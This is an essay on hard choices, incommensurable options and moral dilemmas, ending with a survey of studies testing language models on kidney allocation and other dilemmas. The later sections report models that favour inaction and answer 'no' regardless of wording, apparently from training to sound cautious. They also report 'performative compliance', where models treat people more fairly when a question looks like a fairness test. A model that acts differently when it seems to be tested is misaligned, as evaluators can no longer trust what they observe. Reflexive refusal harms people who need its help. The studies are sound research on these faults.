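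Developers could also train a model on choices that people have labelled as incommensurable. Wang thinks this could work in theory but not in practice, because most people have no experience distinguishing "incommensurable" from "equal" or "I'm not sure". Philosophers could provide the labels, but their judgments would not represent the public's. He also argues that training a model to follow several written principles does not solve the problem, because training still combines the objectives into a single score.

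### Many weights instead of one

Wang's own proposal is based on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each have a permissible ranking. A machine could likewise contain several models with different weights, and prefer one option to another only if every model ranked it higher.

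Suppose that it is permissible to value the promise at anything from 0.1 to 0.5 lives. The machine then needs only two models, one for each end of the range:

| Plan | Score if the promise is worth 0.1 lives | Score if the promise is worth 0.5 lives |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| South, 40% chance | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| South, 42% chance | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| South, 50% chance | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both models rank South higher at 42% than at 40%, but only one ranks it above North at either figure. The machine therefore reports a hard choice before and after the small improvement, as the coordinator does. At 50%, both models rank South above North. The choice is hard whenever South's chance is between 38% and 46%.

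In the table, two scores for each plan are enough to produce the non-transitive pattern. This helps with a problem that Laitinen and Sahlgren raise. They argue that because parity is not transitive, a machine could not work it out from the features of each option separately. People would have to supply data about pairs of options, and 100 plans make 4,950 pairs. They also warn that value often does not rise in proportion to what a machine can measure, and this still applies here. A tenth car, for instance, is worth much less to its owner than the first.

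Planners can already handle uncertain weights, but they usually do so by producing a complete ranking again. If a planner treats every value from 0.1 to 0.5 as equally likely to be correct, it can use the average, 0.3. North then scores 2.1 and beats South at 40%. A more cautious planner might compare the worst possible scores, and South would then win by 2.0 to 1.9. Both planners choose a winner, whereas Wang's machine would report a hard choice.

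Wang stresses that treating the weight as uncertain assumes that one weight is correct, while his proposal does not. Collecting more evidence can help if the weight is uncertain, but it cannot identify one correct weight if several are permissible. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) similarly distinguish norms that a machine has yet to learn from norms that nobody has settled. They think that learning people's preferences is not enough for unsettled norms, and that the people affected need to deliberate and be able to reject a design.

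A better objection is that decision theory already has the necessary mathematics. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without the completeness axiom. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, where one option is better than another if every function in the set ranks it higher. This is a serious problem for Goodman's "hard limit", since a computer that can evaluate one function can also evaluate several. Wang's proposal uses the same idea, so the objection does not refute it, but it suggests that the Identification Problem comes from how engineers usually build planners and not from what computers can do.

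Someone still has to choose the range of weights. If the highest permissible value of the promise were 0.25 lives, North could score at most 2.05, and South would clearly win at a 42% chance. The machine would also treat a 45.9% chance as a hard choice and a 46.1% chance as an easy one, which looks arbitrary if Broome is right that the boundary is vague. But people may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number. Wang has not tested the proposal, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one set of weights.

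### Could a machine settle a hard choice?

Suppose a machine correctly reports that North and South are incommensurable. It could easily toss a coin or fall back on one of its models, but neither would resolve the choice in Wang's sense, which means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, without learning new facts. If Sartre's student had resolved his choice this way, he would have changed what mattered most to him.

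To do the same, a machine would have to change its own objectives, and Wang thinks no existing system can do this as people do. Some programs can adjust their own reward functions, but they follow higher-level rules that people designed for human purposes. He calls this the Resolution Problem. It is less clear-cut than the Identification Problem, because a program could easily raise the weight it gives the promise after a close case, and the dispute is over whether such a change could ever amount to deliberation.

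Wang is not sure anyone should try to build such a machine. It might adopt objectives that people do not share, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to keep some decisions for themselves. But if society ever wanted to hold machines accountable for hard choices, a random choice would not be enough, because it would not come from the machine's own objectives.

Laitinen and Sahlgren similarly argue that robots cannot create reasons by committing themselves in the way Chang describes, because they have no will or authority of their own. Designers cannot easily do it for them. A robot programmed always to favour North over South does not face a hard choice, but it may face a new one when South's chances improve. Designers may also lack the authority to commit on other people's behalf, just as someone who rigs a voting machine controls the result without making the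 voters' decision for them.

Human commitments also create new hard choices, as Laitinen and Sahlgren acknowledge, so this point is weaker than it seems. A policy can be useful even if it does not settle every case. Laitinen and Sahlgren also suggest looking more closely at a simpler approach, in which the robot would treat both options as good enough, toss a coin and carry on.

### Handing the choice to a person

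Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and wait for a human decision. People would decide only the cases in which the options are on a par, rather than approve everything a machine does. This fits her theory well, since she holds that a person can create a reason that settles the matter.

Wang criticises both Chang and Goodman for not looking closely enough at particular kinds of AI, especially language models, though he notes that Goodman wrote before ChatGPT existed. He also says they do not explain why machines must recognise hard choices, when nobody demanded this of older software. He thinks it is a mistake to define hard choices in terms of reasons, because machines do not respond to reasons. A self-driving car may always avoid a route with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, but it does not understand why.

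This last criticism does not seem to damage Chang's proposal, because a machine can detect cases that people would find hard without understanding reasons, just as a smoke alarm can detect smoke without understanding fire. Wang also complains that neither of them offers a constructive proposal, which is unfair to Chang, who proposes handing the choice to a person.

His strongest objection is that there is often no time to consult a person. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. In the rescue case, suppose that waiting for the coordinator's answer would cut each group's chance of rescue by a tenth. North's expected number of lives saved would fall from 1.8 to 1.62, and South's from 2.0 to 1.8. The delay would reduce the expected number of lives saved by roughly the difference between the two plans. The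 coordinator may also know no better than the machine which plan to choose. The delay would be worthwhile only if it matters a great deal that a person makes the decision.

Chang has a partial answer, because she allows reasons such as saving time to justify a coin toss. Handing the choice to people works best when taking time to deliberate does little harm, as when a committee decides how to allocate organs over the coming years. When a boat has to leave before dark, the coordinator would do better to have chosen a policy before anyone needs rescuing, for example that the boat should keep its promise whenever the models disagree.

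## Dilemmas in which every option is wrong

Even with a policy for deciding where to send the boat, the coordinator may wrong the people she leaves behind. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* (1979), a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children may live and that she must choose which. If she refuses, both will die. She gives up her daughter, Eva, to save her son, Jan.

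Ranking her duties would not help Sophie, because the same duty protects both children and a duty cannot override itself. She has a compelling reason to choose one child, since both will die if she refuses, but she may still do wrong by choosing. Gowans (1994) argues that the important question about moral conflicts is whether people can always avoid wrongdoing, not whether every conflict has a best resolution. This question is broader than whether there are moral dilemmas in the strict sense, because someone might do wrong even by taking the best option.

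### The argument from "ought implies can"

Many philosophers think that nobody can be in a situation where every option is wrong, because the idea leads to a contradiction. Let A be saving Jan and B be saving Eva. If O means "Sophie ought to" and C means "Sophie can", her dilemma consists of three claims:

1. OA (she ought to save Jan)
2. OB (she ought to save Eva)
3. ¬C(A & B) (she cannot save both)

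These do not contradict each other. Even "she ought to save Jan" and "she ought not to save Jan" (OA and O¬A) are not strictly contradictory, because the denial of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that she ought to save Jan". The contradiction appears only when we add two principles:

4. **Ought implies can:** if she ought to do something, she can do it.
5. **Agglomeration:** if OA and OB, then O(A & B).

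By agglomeration, Sophie ought to save both children. But she cannot save both, so by "ought implies can" she has no obligation to do so. These conclusions, O(A & B) and ¬O(A & B), contradict each other, so we have to give up at least one of the five claims.

A second argument uses two different principles. Under deontic consistency, the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden (OA → ¬O¬A). Under the other principle, a duty to do something brings a duty to do whatever that makes unavoidable. If Sophie saves Eva, she cannot save Jan, so her duty to save Eva brings a duty not to save Jan. But she also has a duty to save him, which violates deontic consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these principles harder to deny than the first pair, although philosophers have mostly debated the first pair.

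### Which claim to give up

Philosophers disagree about how to avoid the contradiction in the first argument:

| Philosopher | Response |
|---|---|
| Bernard Williams | Give up agglomeration |
| E. J. Lemmon | Give up "ought implies can" |
| Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman | Deny that there are moral dilemmas |
| Ruth Barcan Marcus | Accept dilemmas, and deny that they make a moral code inconsistent |

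Williams pointed out that someone in Sophie's position thinks she ought to save each child, not that she ought to save both, and she is able to save each. This describes Sophie well, but Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, shows that we can't simply abandon agglomeration. Suppose the law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He clearly ought to do alternative service, but to prove this in the usual logic we must first combine his two duties. Beirlaen proposes combining duties only when the person can fulfil both, so we can still conclude that Smith ought to do alternative service without concluding that Sophie ought to save both children.

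This repair does not affect the second argument. People who think such dilemmas exist usually answer it by denying that a duty to do something includes a duty to bring about its unavoidable results. There is some reason to agree with them. A doctor who ought to give a patient bad news will unavoidably upset him, but it sounds odd to say that she has a duty to upset him.

Other reasons to doubt "ought implies can" have nothing to do with dilemmas. If a man gambles away money he owes, we may say that he ought to repay it today even though he can't. But he made himself unable to pay, while Sophie did nothing to bring about her situation. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets aside conflicts that people create by their own wrongdoing. If the coordinator had knowingly promised her only boat to both groups, she would break a promise whatever she did, but the conflict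 would result from her own wrongdoing and not from a flaw in morality.

Conee kept the principles and rejected dilemmas. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) quotes Conee's verdict that a conflict between absolute obligations "is absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible".

Marcus argued that a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, everyone can always obey all of them. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a black two is played against a red ace, but they are consistent because with a lucky deal this never happens. The duties to save Jan and to save Eva are likewise consistent, because a mother can fulfil both in a world without the guard. This answers the charge that a moral code with dilemmas is nonsense. It does not settle what Sophie should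 do, and someone who accepts both "ought implies can" and agglomeration still faces a contradiction.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who believes that such dilemmas exist has to reject some plausible principles. But the arguments cannot show that those principles are more certain than the judgement that Sophie wrongs whichever child she gives up.

### A duty to save one or the other

People who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist say that Sophie's duty is only to save one child or the other, O(A ∨ B), and that she fulfils it by saving Jan. Similarly, if a swimmer can save only one of two drowning strangers, few people would say that he does wrong whichever he saves.

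The reply is less convincing for Sophie, because she has to pick which child will die, rather than just leave one without help. Most parents would consider making that choice forbidden. If picking either child is forbidden, it is harder to believe that either choice becomes innocent just because the guard has ruled out everything else.

Sayre-McCord defends the reply on moral grounds. He argues that saying Sophie does wrong whatever she does treats a victim as a wrongdoer, and that it is unfair to demand the impossible of anyone. He suggests taking any moral theory that allows dilemmas and adding an exception, so that whenever the theory would impose two duties that a person cannot both fulfil, it requires only one or the other. If impossible demands are unfair under the original theory, the new theory is better by the original's standards.

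Sayre-McCord considers the objection that he has described a better morality without showing that it is the one we have. An unfair law, for example, stays in force even if we agree that the country would be better off without it. He replies that morality differs from law, because finding a fairer set of principles gives us a reason to doubt that the old ones were really the principles of morality. This may be right, but it assumes that morality cannot leave someone with only wrong options, which his opponents deny.

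His argument also depends on taking "wrong" to imply that blame or guilt is appropriate. If someone says that Sophie failed Eva but that nobody may blame her for it, the charge of unfairness is much weaker.

### What guilt can prove

Williams and Marcus also used moral residue to argue that such dilemmas exist. Moral residue is the guilt, regret, apology or compensation that remains fitting after someone makes the best available choice. Suppose Sartre's student joins the Free French. He will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother, and we would think less of him if he didn't. But if he had stayed, he would also have felt guilty, and just as appropriately. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

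Williams explained this by comparing conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If the coordinator believes that South has a 30% chance and then learns that it is 40%, she drops the old belief and does not miss it. But a desire she cannot satisfy may persist, and so may a duty she does not fulfil. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The comparison with desire makes the regret understandable but does not show that it is correct.

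One objection to the argument is that the right response may be regret rather than guilt. Imagine an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. As McConnell points out, regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost, even if the loss was unavoidable. Someone who insists that Sartre's student should feel guilt or remorse has already assumed that he did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

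The other objection is that it can be natural to feel guilty without having done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bill, who is driving carefully when a seven-year-old boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy coming, but he feels something very like guilt, and we would find it chilling if he calmly said that he owed the parents nothing. Adam Smith called people like Oedipus, who did terrible things in ignorance, "piacular", meaning that they had something to atone for although they were not guilty.

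Together, these objections seem to defeat the argument from residue as a proof that dilemmas exist, but they do not show that residue is a mistake. A philosopher who thinks Sophie did nothing wrong can still agree that she would be wrong to forget about Eva.

### Requirements that nothing can offset

In *Moral Failure*, Tessman (2016) argues that some duties remain binding even when nobody could fulfil them. She distinguishes negotiable requirements from non-negotiable ones. If the coordinator breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch because of an emergency, she can make up for it with another lunch, so the original requirement disappears. A non-negotiable requirement protects something that nothing else can replace. Violating it imposes a loss that no one should have to bear, and no benefit elsewhere makes up for that loss. Sophie's duty to Eva seems non-negotiable, because saving Jan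 does not compensate Eva for anything.

Tessman thinks we recognise these requirements through fast, emotional judgements, in which a person can feel both "I must" and "I can't". Sometimes even considering the alternative would be wrong. Williams gave the example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger and first asks whether morality permits him to prefer his wife. His wife might fairly think he had "one thought too many".

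This explains why people feel bound to do the impossible, but they may not actually be bound. Tessman can answer that people construct morality, partly out of judgements like these, so there are no independent moral facts for the judgements to get wrong. Someone who believes in such facts will not accept that answer.

She admits that leaving such judgements unquestioned is dangerous, since groups can treat a value as sacred and see outsiders as a threat to it. The list of non-negotiable requirements may also change in ways that are hard to justify. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Failure* discusses her example of a conflict between basic health care for everyone and extending lives with expensive technology. If people come to believe that nobody should have to go without the technology, a new impossible duty seems to appear.

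A planner is designed to score every plan that its constraints do not exclude, including plans that a person would find unthinkable. Engineers could exclude such plans before the scoring starts, but only if they anticipated them.

### The obvious question and the tragic question

Deciding what to do and judging what one has done are separate tasks. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, calls "what shall we do?" the obvious question, because every choice raises it. The tragic question is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Nussbaum argues that cost-benefit analysis helps only with the obvious question and often hides the tragic one by making it seem that there is nothing else to ask.

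She thinks the tragic question is worth asking because it leads people to consider how to prevent such choices. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she gives the example of poor parents in India who needed their children's wages and could not send them to school. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal, which made up for some of what the children would have earned. Someone who only compared the value of wages and schooling for each family might not have thought of this.

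On the obvious question of which option to choose, Nussbaum sees an "extremely strong case" for striking out any option that violates a fundamental entitlement when others do not (quoted in Stein, 2009, *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique*). This doesn't help when every option violates one. Stein objects that Nussbaum has no principle for such cases and in practice resolves them in a more or less utilitarian way. If so, even someone who takes tragedy seriously may need something like an optimiser to choose the least bad option.

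### What an optimiser leaves out

If the coordinator values her promise to North at only 0.1 lives, the planner, an optimiser, outputs "South", just as it would have if she had never promised anything. The promise affected the scores, but the output doesn't show that anyone had a claim on the boat.

Decision theorists use "regret" differently, to mean the gap between the result of a choice and the best result another choice would have produced. If the boat goes South and saves five people, the coordinator has broken her promise, but the regret measured in lives saved is zero because going North could have saved at most two.

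Engineers could easily program the software to record which serious requirements each plan violates and to report when every plan violates at least one. In the exam example, a program that counts clashes can also list the affected students so that the university can make other arrangements for them.

A record like this would answer the tragic question only as well as the list allows. In the rescue case, the result depends on how someone has worded the coordinator's duty to rescue people:

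| Plan | If she owes each group a rescue attempt | If she owes an attempt to one group or the other |
|---|---|---|
| North | Fails South | Violates nothing |
| South | Fails North and breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |

The software reports that no option is innocent under the first wording, but that North is innocent under the second. The first wording may suit a coordinator whose job is to rescue everyone in her area, while the second fits a passer-by who happens to own a boat. Comparing the scores cannot show which wording is right, so the people who write the list have to take a side in the dispute about Sophie.

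### Apology, compensation and prevention

If the boat goes South, a rational response can continue after the choice. The coordinator may still owe North an apology. Sayre-McCord thinks people can owe one just for disappointing expectations that others were entitled to have. W. D. Ross thought that even someone who rightly breaks a small promise should make it up to the person they let down.

A machine could do some of this better than a busy coordinator. It could radio North as soon as it chose South, so that the two people there could look for shelter instead of watching for a boat. It could also explain the decision. But an apology normally comes from someone who takes responsibility, and a planner has no responsibility to take. If a language model told the people at North that it was sorry, they could fairly question whether anyone was. The coordinator or the rescue service would have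 to apologise, and could do so even if they had let the software choose.

Compensation is easier to automate, because it depends more on resources than on feelings. The software could put North first in line for a boat at dawn, or start a claim for payment, though the operators would still have to provide the boat and the money. If someone in North died overnight, a payment to the family might be appropriate, but on Tessman's view it would not undo the failure.

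Marcus thought that dilemmas also give people a duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that they can fulfil all their duties. In her example, as Greenspan (1983) describes it, a doctor ought to save each of two patients who equally need his attention, but he cannot save both. A hospital that often puts doctors in this position has a reason to hire more doctors. Marcus did not think people could always prevent such conflicts, so they may be unable to fulfil even this duty completely.

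Optimisers are well suited to this task. With a second boat, the coordinator could have kept her promise and tried to rescue both groups, raising the expected number of lives saved from 2.0 to 3.8. A planner can calculate this if someone tells it to include a second boat. It could also estimate how often conflicts will occur. Suppose two groups need rescuing at the same time on 12 evenings a year. If a second boat were available nine times out of ten, conflicts would fall to about one a year. This partly answers Nussbaum's complaint about cost-benefit analysis, although someone still has to decide to run the calculation and pay for the boat.

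People can also prevent conflicts by making fewer commitments. If the coordinator never promised anything, she would never break a promise, but people waiting in the water would have less reason to stay where she could find them. She might do better to promise that the boat will come unless a larger group needs it. That would be honest and would have avoided the conflict with South, but it would have comforted North less. A rescue service could choose the wording in advance and have its software check the boats before anyone makes a promise.

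### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist can recommend all of these responses without believing in moral residue. An apology preserves trust, compensation helps people who suffered a loss, and a second boat saves lives. On this view, none of them shows that the best choice was wrong. R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that good people should have a strong habit of keeping promises and should feel bad about breaking one even when they are right to do so. People who could break promises without discomfort would do it too often, because they are good at inventing excuses.

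If Hare is right, a planner does not need guilt, because it does not make self-serving excuses. Its designers would only have to include the effects of a broken promise in the objective function. If breaking the promise to North would reduce trust in the service, and future rescues would save 0.3 fewer lives as a result, South's total would fall to 1.7 and the planner would choose North.

This approach has the practical advantage of helping the coordinator decide how much effort to put into making amends. She should not spend the next morning writing a perfect apology while another crew is missing. Someone who believes in residue also needs to set such priorities, and can't work them out just from the claim that a requirement remains binding.

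But the reply seems to give the wrong reason for apologising. Suppose both people in North die, nobody else knew about the promise, and the coordinator will never make another. If residue matters only through its effects, she has almost no reason to tell their families what happened, and if the news would only upset them, she has a reason to keep quiet. Many people would think she still owes them the truth. Consequentialists can say that this intuition comes from ordinary cases, where honesty usually has good effects. Their opponents will answer that she owes the families the truth because she gave her word.

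## How language models decide in tests

Unlike a planner, a language model has no list where its designers can look up how much weight it gives to a promise, so researchers give it dilemmas and look for patterns in its answers. Developers replace their models every few months, so results on models from 2024 are already outdated, although several studies from 2026 still rely on such models. Researchers often compare the models' answers with people's, but the human answers are not necessarily right.

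### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to make 14 choices that people had made in an earlier experiment. Each choice is between two patients who need the same kidney, described by their age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many people depend on them. In nine of the pairs, the patients differ in only one of these ways. In the other five they differ in more than one. For example, one pair is a 90-year-old who does not drink and a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times.

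People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models departed from their own most common answers much less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B (2024) to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), one of the newest models in the study, did so 3.6% of the time.

The human figure measures disagreement between people, so these figures don't show that a model is more decisive than a person. If 83 out of 100 rescue officers would always send the boat North and 17 would always send it South, 17% of their answers would go against the majority, although none of them hesitated. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult the same model many times, so its answers should vary as much as the public's do. That makes sense if the model is supposed to represent public opinion. But a doctor who gave the kidney to the less favoured patient in one case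 out of six, just to reflect the public's disagreement, would treat similar patients differently for no good reason.

The researchers tested indecision more directly by adding the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly often across all kinds of cases, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more often than the other models but much less often than people. Replacing the coin with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

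A coin flip does not always express hesitation, though. When the models answered each question without memory of earlier ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) flipped the coin every time in two cases where the patients differed only in their drinking. That looks like a firm policy of ignoring drinking in those cases. People's coin flips are also hard to interpret. In Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may flip a coin to avoid responsibility for the result, which is understandable but doesn't show that the patients have equal claims.

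Experimenters also sometimes discourage models from hesitating. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on dilemmas from earlier studies of people. When a model occasionally replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose one of the options. This makes the answers easier to compare with people's, but it removes some evidence of indecision.

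Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. Qwen3 14B (2025) improved the most. Its accuracy in predicting the same people's choices in new cases rose from 58% to 77% without a coin and from 45% to 66% with one. A decision tree, a much simpler program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions from the data, did about as well, at 78% and 64%.

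None of the four models flipped the coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they flipped it quite often, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. So the models learned that people are sometimes undecided without learning which cases make them undecided.

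A decisive model can still be rational in the sense of consistency, since always picking the same patient can satisfy all four axioms. Its decisiveness would be a fault in the substantive sense if some of these pairs really are incommensurable and the model treats one patient as clearly better. How often people flip coins doesn't show whether the pairs are incommensurable.

### How the models rank patients

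In another experiment, 289 people and the same models compared eight kinds of patient, who were either young or old, drank rarely or often, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank. A programmer could give a planner the same strict order of priorities, but nobody wrote one for these models. People usually put age first too, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank often and had had cancer.

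A strict order that ranks age above health is consistent, but it can be unreasonable. It implies that no difference in health, however large, could make up for a difference in age. If it extends to gambles, it also violates the continuity axiom, because even a tiny chance of helping a younger patient would outweigh any benefit to an older one. Many people would consider that a mistake, though a defender of strict priorities would not.

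When one transplant candidate was better in every respect, the models agreed with people, over 90% of whom agreed with each other. In contested cases, most models often preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. They put more weight on the years of life that a transplant would add and on how much the patient could work afterwards, while people put more weight on how long the patient had already waited. A utilitarian might side with the models on the years of life, but someone who thinks that patients earn a claim by waiting would side with the people. The comparison doesn't show which group is right.

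Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most consistent model. It preferred the same patients when the researchers shuffled the cases, swapped the two descriptions, or removed its memory of earlier answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in five of the 14 pairs when the researchers swapped the descriptions. This is inconsistent by any standard, because the order of the descriptions is morally irrelevant.

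### When the answer is usually "no"

Suppose the rescue boat is heading North, and the coordinator asks a chatbot whether to redirect it to South. Now suppose the boat is heading South instead, and she asks whether to redirect it to North. If the chatbot tells her to leave the boat alone both times, it has favoured North in one case and South in the other. Psychologists call this tendency to prefer inaction "omission bias". A chatbot could also be biased towards the word "no". It might answer "no" to both "Should I redirect the boat?" and "Should I leave the boat on its course?", although those answers contradict each other.

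*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from before 2025, for two biases. The first of its four studies compared the models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

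Both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and gave them to 474 new participants and the models. They also persisted in everyday conflicts from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate. A final study suggested that the biases come from training models to be good chatbots. Llama 3.1 did not show them after its initial training on text, but it did after its developers gave it this further training. Another version, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not show them. Perhaps people reward chatbots for sounding cautious, and refusing to act sounds cautious even when it does more harm.

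The first study also included nine problems in which people's own interests conflicted with the good of a group. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because a chatbot that recommends a large donation does not have to pay for it.

### Larger models and repeated inaction

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study, covers newer models and many more dilemmas. It has 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend can put the deer down but is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have him do it. In the other, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version but lets it die quickly in the second. Answering "yes" to one and "no" to the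 other leads to the same result for the deer in both versions.

The table gives the share of dilemmas in which each model answered in each way. The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same result both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
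| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In all three families with two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often. This is encouraging, but three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both least often of all the models, but it had more of the opposite bias. It often answered "yes" to both, so the result changed in 29% of its answers, compared with about 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

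The dilemmas also make the problem look more common than it is. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer a larger set of dilemmas as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the ones where the answers differed. On average, the eight models answered "no" twice in about 30% of the selected dilemmas but in only about 17% of a random sample from the whole set. The selection doesn't make the results wrong, but it means they describe difficult cases.

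A more serious problem is that doing nothing always meant answering "no". A model biased toward the word "no" would therefore seem to have omission bias. Since Cheung and colleagues found both biases in earlier models, some of the double refusals may have little to do with a preference for inaction.

It is also debatable whether omission bias is irrational. Someone might think that the friend should decide about the deer and that they should not interfere either way. They would answer "no" twice without contradicting themselves, because they care about their own role as well as the deer. A utilitarian would call this a mistake. As with Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart, whether the two answers are inconsistent depends on which differences it is rational to care about. The bias towards "no" is a clearer fault, whether or not people share it, because the word itself doesn't matter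 in any moral theory.

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the models to think more. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a general moral principle before answering, reduced the double refusals on average. The other two prompts increased them. Both had the model give a first answer, then either argue against it and answer again or imagine the reversed situation. The researchers suspect that a model that starts with a hasty "no" goes on to defend it. If so, extra reasoning helps only when it comes before the answer. The two helpful prompts also made the models answer "yes" to both versions more often, so they did not simply remove a bias.

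Small changes in layout can also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models answered moral questions differently when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. The results of any study that presents its dilemmas in only one format may be due to that format.

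A model that passed all these tests could still give terrible advice, just as a consistent planner could. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make this general point in the title of a comment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. These experiments can reveal inconsistency, but passing them shows little about whether a model responds to the right reasons.

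### Keeping to one moral theory

Models may be inconsistent because nobody has specified which values they should use. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this by having models adopt a single ethical approach (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics). For each approach, they asked three variations of a question about the same situation, such as a conflict between telling the truth and preventing harm. They then translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair for contradictions.

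For example, if a model reasoning as a deontologist said in one answer that every lie is forbidden and in another that a lie is permissible to save a life, the translations of those answers would contradict each other. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the approach and the situation.

The 78% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The three models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, are all small, and the first two date from before 2025. The questions also differed slightly in substance, so some changes in the answers may have been reasonable. A deontologist can believe that lying is generally wrong but make an exception for lying to a murderer at the door, and a translation that drops the exception creates a contradiction that wasn't in the original. Gemini-based software did part of the translation with human help, which could have introduced more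 mistakes.

The standard here is logic, so applying it requires no human answers. But a model's failure doesn't show that people would do better. Many people would probably also contradict themselves if someone asked them to argue as a Kantian three times and then translated every sentence into logic.

### Hiding who someone is

Fairness tests usually state a person's race or gender outright, which may alert a model that has learned to be careful around such labels. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) examined what happens without the labels by writing three versions of each of 100 everyday dilemmas. The first version did not mention race or gender, the second stated them, and the third gave the same information as a logic puzzle with one solution, using clues such as "A and B have the same gender".

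The researchers tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and older ones such as GPT-4o. For each dilemma, human raters had decided which option was better for the person in the story. The researchers counted how often a model chose the better option when it had no information about the person but switched to the worse one when it had information about their race and gender. On average, these switches were 4.4 percentage points more common with the puzzle than with plain labels. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points.

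The difference remained among only the puzzles the models had solved correctly, so it does not come from mistakes about who the person was. Shafiei and colleagues call it performative compliance, meaning that a model behaves fairly when the question looks like a test of fairness. That may be right, but on average the results became worse for every group, including men and White people, which prejudice against minorities cannot fully explain. Working through a difficult puzzle may make some models harsher, although the researchers argue that a general disturbance should have increased the favourable switches just as much.

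When the puzzle replaced the labels, the balance of favourable over unfavourable switches for women fell in 11 of the 13 models in the main analysis, which is unlikely to be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell from −1.4 to −3.5 percentage points, but with GPT-4o it rose from −1.1 to +6.8, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The figures for individual models are quite uncertain. The shift against women was generally smallest in the most advanced models and largest in small open ones.

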